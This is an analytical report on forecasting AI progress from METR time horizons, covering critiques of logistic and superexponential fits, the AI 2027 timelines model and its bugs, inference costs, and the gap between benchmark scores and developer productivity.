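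The paper later appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its earlier title had been a question. The abstract kept the disclaimer about forecasting and added a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The paper's fits justify questioning whether growth is exponential much better than they justify concluding that it isn't.

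### What the next model refuted

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can at most double after that. o3 was a leading model in spring 2025, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on the costs of AI progress, puts its time horizon at about an hour and a half. If the inflection point came in June 2025, the ceiling would therefore be roughly three or four hours.

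When the preprint came out, METR had already published an estimate above that ceiling, 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped one model earlier. That estimate alone could not rule out their curve, because its confidence interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes. The result for Opus 4.6, which METR measured within weeks of the preprint, was enough to rule it out. The estimate was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the implied ceiling. When METR left out the public tasks, its estimate was about seven hours, also well above the ceiling.

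This refutes the fitted curve with its inflection in June 2025. It tests the two-component model less directly, because that model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and only then levels off. Opus 4.6 was above both lines, but the predicted plateau was still in the future.

Under this forecast, the reasoning term could at most double after June 2026, and the base term was already near its ceiling. Cotra's version of the long-run trend would have reached about ten hours in July, a generous estimate here because it started from Opus 4.5. The plateau should therefore have been no higher than about 20 hours. If the work-week horizon reported in the November results is right, this forecast failed too.

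These two failures show that fitting a logistic curve to 15 points is a poor way to predict when growth will slow. They don't show that growth will stay exponential, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would fit all the results so far, and past horizons alone can never rule one out.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to people who treat this as a reason to expect flattening soon. He cites the United Nations, which repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, though they kept falling. He also cites the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, which repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would slow, though it didn't. His third example is the failure of Ge and colleagues' curve.

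Alexander says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. When nobody does, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the present is a random moment in the trend's lifetime, and the trend is T years old, then

chance of lasting at least x more years = T ÷ (T + x)

Setting x equal to T gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The average is infinite, because the formula gives so much probability to very long lives. Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Its chance of surviving another two years is therefore 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, and its chance of ending sooner is 22%, the figure Alexander gives.

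That figure depends on the starting date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began two years ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. There is a good case for the later date, since he says a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape, and Epoch AI found such a change when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

A forecaster who extends the 89-day doubling time is relying on the younger trend. That trend must last another 22 months to get from 12 to 2,000 hours, and the rule gives this a chance of only about 53%. The 196-day trend can more plausibly be called seven years old, but it needs four years to reach the same horizon, and the rule gives that a 64% chance. The forecaster can't use the older trend's age to estimate how long the younger trend's faster growth will last. The rule also predicts only that the trend's shape will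 change, which could mean faster growth as easily as a plateau.

Alexander's examples aren't a fair sample, because he chose them from failed predictions of a slowdown. His own article includes a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record. It climbed through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. To estimate how often exponentials continue, someone would have to choose a set of trends without knowing how they turned out, then count how many continued. The failed predictions do show that experts are bad at timing a slowdown, but not how likely one is.

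He also argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must either model the causes of progress or explain why they reject Lindy's Law. This is reasonable, but the same demand applies to a forecaster who gives a date for reaching that level. Under Lindy's Law, the fast trend has little better than even odds of lasting 22 months, so the law cannot support a confident date in either direction.

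### What has to keep growing

A trend in capability continues only as long as its causes do. To sustain it, AI companies have to spend more each year, buy more chips, find power for them, obtain or generate suitable data, and discover new methods as older ones stop yielding gains. A line fitted to past horizons contains no information about any of these.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds one of them in by assuming that horizons grow in proportion to compute:

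future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

The formula uses the logarithms of annual growth factors, so if horizons have doubled every four months while compute grew fourfold a year, and compute growth then falls to twofold, the doubling time becomes eight months. The paper applies the formula to OpenAI's models and the company's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. It finds longer delays for more distant milestones, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The 80% horizon is delayed more than the 50% horizon for the same reason.

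Proportional growth is a strong assumption. METR found that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that other inputs can change the pace of progress on their own. This does not show that progress would continue at the same pace if compute growth fell, because Anthropic was adding compute throughout.

METR looked for obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow progress over the following 12 months. According to Infobae, METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the study and lacked confidence in this conclusion. Zvi adds that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the obstacles. Even if METR is right, its conclusion covers only 12 months, which is too short to support most of the dates in the table of doubling times.

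Forecasters also worry about chips. Epoch AI has written that a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that need to keep a lot of text in memory. It expects the shortage to raise prices for the most capable models, though more efficient methods could soften the effect for ordinary users. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. These agents would compete with training runs for the same supply chain.

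Spending on agents is rising at a rate that clearly cannot last. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for another year, the figure would reach about $785,000 a day per researcher. Nobody predicts this, because everyone can see what it would require. It is harder to see what the capability trend would require to continue, and Ord argues that the way companies draw their charts can hide this.

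### The cost behind the line

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord gives the example of two charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on a mathematics exam against compute, with only the horizontal compute axis on a logarithmic scale. The scores rise in a roughly straight line, which means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by about the same factor.

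Raising the exam score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. On an ordinary axis, the same line would rise quickly and then almost flatten. Ord notes that running a model many times and keeping the best answer produces a similar picture, so one can't tell from the charts alone whether o1 does better than brute force, though he thinks it probably does.

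Ord (2025) applies this worry to METR's trend in a later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR lets each model use compute until its performance stops improving, regardless of the cost. Ord asks how much a model then costs for each hour of human work it replaces. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. If longer horizons keep requiring more money per hour, the chart will show what is possible at any price.

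Ord calls this moderate evidence. He had to read the costs off a METR chart covering a small set of models, and he suspects that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also objects that longer tasks naturally need more compute, just as they need more human hours. An agent does not become less competitive when its total cost rises if the human's cost rises equally fast. Ord's hourly measure allows for this in principle, so the dispute is about the data. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from spending more on compute relative to human cost, with some exceptions such as results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

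In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that once a model reaches a new level of capability, the cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, models reason more concisely and chips improve. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens (pieces of text) in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Allowing for December's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI concedes that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and that costs could fall more slowly in future.

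The two positions are compatible. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, but also that the price of any given score had fallen remarkably fast. Forecasters therefore have two dates to estimate, one when a model can first do a task and one when it becomes economical to use. If an agent initially costs ten times as much as a person, then at Epoch AI's rates of price decline it would match the person's cost in 12 to about 17 months. METR's line gives only the first date, and if Ord is right that hourly costs at the frontier are rising, the gap between the two dates will grow.

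Ord also doubts that developers can keep improving reasoning models by extending their reinforcement learning. From the same pair of o1 charts, he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the estimate fragile, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the charts contain few points. It cites a smaller study in which a better training method more than doubled the slope. Such an improvement would keep the capability line straight for longer at the same cost, but forecasters can't tell from the line when the next one will come.

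## Acceleration as an assumption in the AI 2027 timelines model

Extending METR's trend in a straight line assumes that the doubling time will stay the same. The timelines model behind AI 2027 gave almost even odds that the doubling time would keep shrinking, and that choice can move the model's forecast date by more than a year and a half.

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. AI systems then take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, though its members' median dates were somewhat later.

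*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model that supports the 2027 date. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR. They define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents per research engineer on 5% of its compute. The AI does not have to be good at choosing which experiments to run.

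### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The table shows its median inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets. Horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
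| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

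The model started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month tasks in a real company would probably be enough. He raised this to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with better feedback than real work and the people METR timed were not the best experts.

A computer program draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the resulting spread of dates. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, but his interval ended in 2033.

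Lifland gave more weight to the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the estimated time to close each remaining gap. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for reaching longer horizons, 6 for learning to work without outside feedback, and about 7 for becoming fast and cheap enough. Four smaller gaps brought the total to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. This method gave him a median of December 2028. After considering factors outside both models, he settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028, while professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033.

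### Why the horizon becomes infinite

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, the time needed for all future doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite, ten times the length of the first doubling. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029.

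If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Lifland's required horizon is about 16.3 doublings above 15 minutes, which takes 37 months on this schedule, or 73 if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. Jurkovic's is about 10 doublings above 15 minutes, which takes 29 months, or 45 at a constant doubling time. Their required horizons differ by a factor of 80, which puts their dates 28 months apart if the doubling time is constant but only eight months apart if it shortens.

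In June 2025, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the verbal description of the curve into an equation. With these inputs, and t in months, it is

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
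| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two curves are too close to distinguish using METR's measurements. After 45 months the equation breaks down, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. titotal accepted that this does not make the curve wrong, because a formula can be a good approximation for a limited period and the model stops using this one once the AI reaches the required horizon.

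The date when the projected time horizon becomes infinite depends on only two numbers, the current doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If each doubling is 10% shorter, the limit is 25 months away when the first doubling takes 2.5 months and 90 months away when it takes 9. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 90 months away when each doubling is 5% shorter and 30 months away when each is 15% shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a range for the doubling time but originally fixed the shortening at 10%, even though it affects the date just as much.

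### The second source of acceleration

The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research. At the start, AI tools make algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier is 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. In the model, half of all progress comes from additional compute, which AI does not speed up. Lifland's 8.5 therefore makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast ((8.5 + 1) ÷ 2).

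This speed-up applies to every growth curve the program uses, so even the "exponential" case accelerates in calendar time. The group added a clarification after titotal objected to the name. With Lifland's median inputs, the first method gives a superhuman coder in September 2028 if each doubling would take the same time without the speed-up, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). If each doubling would instead be 10% shorter than the last, the date is January 2027, two months before the date in the story.

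### What supports the curve

titotal, a computational physicist, found the arguments for the curve thin. One of them concerned the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which seemed to have become shorter. titotal showed that a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it would weaken the case for acceleration. The authors withdrew the argument.

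They had also pointed to METR's finding that horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months since 2019. titotal replied that this could be a temporary burst or a change to a faster but steady pace. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the recent data are weak evidence and relies on two conceptual arguments instead. It concludes that the original 45% was too low.

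One argument for acceleration is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends much more on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that learns these skills for one long project can use them on the next. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

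METR made the other argument. An AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task a human expert can do, however long the task, has an infinite 80% horizon by definition. If such an AI is ever built, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point, because an exponential never reaches infinity. titotal found an infinite horizon hard to take seriously, since a human with enough time could accomplish almost anything.

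Lifland answers with a thought experiment about human programmers running 100 times as fast. Each could attempt a task 100 times in the time an ordinary programmer needs to attempt it once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the programmer can recognise a success, the programmer has an 87% chance of completing the task. This holds for tasks of any length, as long as the chance per attempt doesn't fall much below 2%.

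This makes an infinite horizon less strange than it sounds, but it is very little evidence about how horizons would get there. They could double at a constant rate for years and then shoot up once AI had mastered long projects. The AI Futures Project considers this conceivable but thinks the doubling rate is more likely to increase gradually. The model requires that increase to begin at 15-minute horizons, and neither argument is strong for horizons that short. Lifland's intuition, from his experience as a programmer, is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months.

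Past data can't settle the question either. titotal fitted the superexponential curve and another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results. Both fitted almost perfectly, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them.

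| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's horizon | Reaches Lifland's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

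The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on its own blog.

### A start of 15 nanoseconds

The date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a Reddit user called mambo-12345 replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The model still gave a median of 2035 for a superhuman coder. titotal took this as a sign that the curve was badly chosen.

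Lifland replied that if doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, anyone who shortens the starting horizon must also lengthen the doubling time. Going from 15 to 30 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months. This explains the strange result, but it also shows how much the model depends on the doubling time in the spring of 2025, for which METR's own figures ranged from 3.5 to 7 months.

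### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the simulation in reverse from 2025 to see whether it could reproduce the past. It put the speed of AI progress in 2022 at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 should mean no help from AI. Taken literally, AI tools were slowing research down. Jurkovic had estimated that they made algorithmic research 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The superexponential curve also missed METR's past horizons badly, while the exponential one came closer.

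The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the program to interpolate the amount by which AI speeds up research, which is the multiplier minus one. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, this gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The program interpolated the whole multiplier instead, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. It therefore made research much too fast in the years before a superhuman coder and too slow in the past. Correcting this bug alone delays the median by about nine months.

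The group still disputes part of the test. When it repeated the backward run with Lifland's inputs, the exponential curve fitted substantially better than in titotal's plot, and the group suspects that titotal made an error. It also argues that a backward run should not be used to choose between curves, because METR's series is noisy and combines three benchmarks with different properties. It gives little weight to models before GPT-3.5 because it considers a two-second horizon for GPT-3 nearly meaningless.

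That is a fair reason not to choose a curve by its fit to the oldest points, but the group should still have tested the fit. With the bug corrected, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential curve fits it worse. The group attributes the good fit largely to luck, because it had never checked, and says that checking would have led it to find the bug before publication.

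### The graph and the unused fit

A graph on the AI 2027 website showed METR's results with a curve rising steeply towards 2027. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo later shared versions with new results added, presenting them as modest evidence for the forecast. titotal found that the timelines model had not produced the curve. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and the graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve poorly.

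The AI Futures Project apologised and replaced the graph. It also found another bug, which had applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon. It maintains that titotal overstates the harm, because the mistaken curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new results would have supported the real model more strongly. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the graph exaggerated the evidence, but readers who judged the model by the curve's fit were still looking at the wrong curve.

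titotal made a similar complaint about benchmarks and gaps. Its write-up fits an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never uses the result. Each forecaster entered a personal estimate of when AI would match the best humans, and Jurkovic's most likely date, in mid to late 2025, fell before the fitted 80% range began. The S-curve itself depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit implied that scores had nearly stopped rising.

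The AI 2027 team defends the guessed ceiling and the personal adjustments, arguing that human experts had already shown that higher scores were possible. They accept that the write-up was unclear and that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and they dropped that step from the next model.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

The group also made changes in response to criticisms from another reader, Peter Johnson, and a few changes of its own. Together with the corrections, these moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It considers revisions of this size normal in a young field and rejects titotal's description of the model as "bad".

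titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The complaint is that the authors presented one as rigorous research, attached it to a gripping story and promoted it on podcasts, and that some people then based life decisions on it. titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans that would still work if AI developed in unexpected ways.

Lifland replies that people can't avoid making some estimate. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for benefits spread over a career. They in effect assume that AGI is far away if they ignore it as too speculative, or that it may be close if they avoid long commitments. Calling a choice "robust to uncertainty" is of little help until someone estimates how likely the possibilities are. Lifland would rather adjust an explicit model by judgement than rely on judgement alone. Zvi Mowshowitz also defends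 publishing an imperfect model that others can criticise and improve.

The counter-argument is that a bad formal model can be worse than an honest guess. By titotal's count, the first method has nine adjustable numbers and the second adds about five more, while METR's series had only 11 data points. With so much freedom, modellers can unintentionally arrive at the date they already expected, and the simulation then makes their opinion look like independent evidence. Readers who would discount a guess may not discount a probability distribution with published code, even if most of its inputs are guesses too.

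Lifland's personal median of 2030 was later than either method's result because he expected unknown errors to delay the date. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's December 2028, so in this case his judgement did better than the calculation. But titotal could find the interpolation bug only because the code was public, and nobody can inspect an intuition in the same way. Publishing the model is therefore easier to defend than the way it was presented, since the warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" appeared eight months after the forecast.

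### How the later models treat the shape of growth

Lifland's first revision, dated May 2025 and posted on the website in June, let the shape of growth change during a simulation instead of fixing it at the start. Doubling times shorten immediately in 25% of simulations and lengthen in 10%. In the rest, they stay constant at first and begin to shorten at some longer horizon. He also replaced the fixed 10% reduction per doubling with a range. titotal thought the delayed version even harder to justify, because the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be used to support it. But a delay fits the argument about long tasks, which Lifland considers stronger at longer horizons.

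This change moved the median of the first method by five months. Allowing for diminishing returns to research moved it by 13.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced both methods. It models the horizon as a function of effective compute instead of time. At the median setting, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, so all future doublings together take 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the first. The horizon can therefore still become infinite, but this happens later if companies add chips or researchers more slowly.

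The model first estimates when AI will replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. In a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a developer explains that time horizons are used only to estimate how much effective compute this requires, as comparisons with the brain were in Biological Anchors. The model then tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until AI matches the best human researcher. Finally, it simulates progress without human researchers, which may accelerate or may stall until more compute arrives.

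With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one with its superexponential curve. Lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point account for about two of those years. Slower growth in compute and staff, the compute needed for experiments, and revised inputs (mostly for time horizons) add about a year each. The group has since moved its dates earlier again.

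The assumed shape of growth still strongly affected the forecast. Kokotajlo found that plain exponential growth delayed his date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034, though a four-month doubling time gave 2030. Lifland tested the curve by estimating how hard various doublings would be before working out what his estimates implied. They implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last when he compared hours with weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. No single percentage fits both results, but he kept the simple formula because he found no better one that was equally simple.

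A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called superexponential trends "unphysical". Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that 50% time horizons are already growing superexponentially, at least on easy-to-check software tasks.

Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time. Nobody could then tell whether horizons were accelerating towards infinity or still doubling steadily. He wanted to extrapolate from coding uplift instead, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added this option, along with one based on revenue. It is much clearer what level of uplift corresponds to full automation than what time horizon does. The group expects uplift to accelerate too, but the exact shape of its curve affects the forecast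 date much less than the shape of the horizon curve does.

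## From test scores to real work

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate coding uplift, which measures an effect on people's work. Time horizons and the ECI are based on test results, so forecasters who use them have to assume that those results carry over to real work. Researchers were disputing that assumption years before METR drew its chart.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers make a mistake when they present a finite set of examples as a test of general ability. They compared this to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave the paper its title, which claims to hold everything in the world. When Grover visits, he finds an odd assortment of rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

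Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. About 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States and about 1% from China. The team behind GLUE collected 30 proposals from colleagues, then dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. Neither team derived its tasks from a theory of vision or language. Raji and colleagues therefore questioned the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. They did not think a bigger collection would help. They wanted benchmarks for narrow, practical tasks, and other methods, such as analysing a system's errors, for anything broader.

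On this view, combining 41 benchmarks, as the ECI does, makes the collection larger but still incomplete. But a forecaster only needs a test whose scores correlate with the outcome she is forecasting, and researchers can check whether they do.

### One bug fix, six problems

Suppose an open-source calendar program shows some meetings an hour late after the clocks change. A developer would need two hours to fix this. Someone turns the repair into a benchmark task, and an AI model passes it. The same model might still not have helped the developer much, for at least six reasons.

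| Problem | In the benchmark | In the developer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative tasks | Every task is a small bug with a known fix | She also plans features, answers users and decides which bugs matter |
| Automatic grading | The fix passes the program's tests | The fix breaks repeating meetings, which no test covers |
| Clean specification | The description names the faulty function and the correct output | A user complains that everything has been wrong since Sunday |
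| Contamination | The model saw the original fix during training | Nobody has fixed the next bug yet |
| Low reliability | The model succeeds in seven attempts out of ten | She doesn't know which three attempts failed |
| Missing context | The code contains everything the model needs | Her team agreed never to change stored times, and nobody wrote it down |

Whether an unreliable AI saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. If the developer can check a fix in half an hour, and redoes the three in ten that fail herself, each bug takes her 1.1 hours on average instead of two. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 2.1 hours, and she would be better off without the AI.

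METR itself warns that its time horizons should be compared to the work of a new hire or a contractor found online, who knows little about the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

A forecast depends heavily on whether the gap between tests and work is constant or growing. In the invented forecast from the start of this report, the horizon has to rise from 10 hours to 2,000 and doubles every four months. If a model's horizon at work is always an eighth of its horizon on tests, the forecast date becomes three doublings, or one year, later. If horizons at work instead take eight months to double, the date becomes two and a half years later, and dates for higher thresholds are delayed even more.

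### Tests that accept too much and too little

The most direct evidence on automatic grading comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent changes the code to solve a problem, and a program then tests the result. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what code a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

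They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the maximum score, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

Even with this allowance, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half the changes that passed the tests. The only problem with some was poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

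METR has much weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a change after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the code quality problems.

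OpenAI found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had such tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes strict tests more misleading, because a model may pass by reproducing the original fix, while a new and equally good solution would fail.

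OpenAI found similar faults in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and traces them to where the tasks come from. Developers write problem descriptions and tests for one another, often during a long exchange, and a test meant to check one particular change may reject a different one that works just as well.

METR's maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of the problems. This is consistent with the audit, because OpenAI had selected the problems that models failed most often, where faulty tests are probably most common. Automatic grading can therefore overstate how much of a model's code is usable and make the last few points on a benchmark nearly impossible to earn honestly.

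### Developers with and without AI

METR has also measured the effect of AI on real work directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, and they had overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

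At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. The trial is good evidence that a model can solve about half of a benchmark and still slow down an expert who knows the code well. We can infer little from it about the models of late 2026. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant admitted keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

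Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that this kind of selection caused much more trouble in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
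| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI (METR 2026). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

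*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this explanation. It estimated that AI made the developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to hold back.

Trials inside companies have found larger gains. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those given an AI code-completion tool finished about 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more, which may explain part of the difference from METR's trial. The researchers counted finished tasks but did not measure the quality of the code, which someone still has to review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that AI agents lengthened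 code reviews, so the gains did not fully carry through to finished software.

### Faster at what?

Even in a trial without selection problems, researchers have to define the gain they are measuring. METR (2026) distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. These can differ a lot because people choose different work once AI makes some tasks easier.

Suppose the calendar developer fixes four bugs in an eight-hour day without AI. With AI, each bug takes her an hour and a half, and a dashboard takes one hour instead of ten. She now fixes four bugs and builds two dashboards a day.

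- On her old tasks, she is 1.3 times as fast.
- Her new day's work would have taken 28 hours without AI, so by that measure she is 3.5 times as fast.
- If a dashboard is worth 80% as much as a bug fix, she produces 1.4 times as much value.

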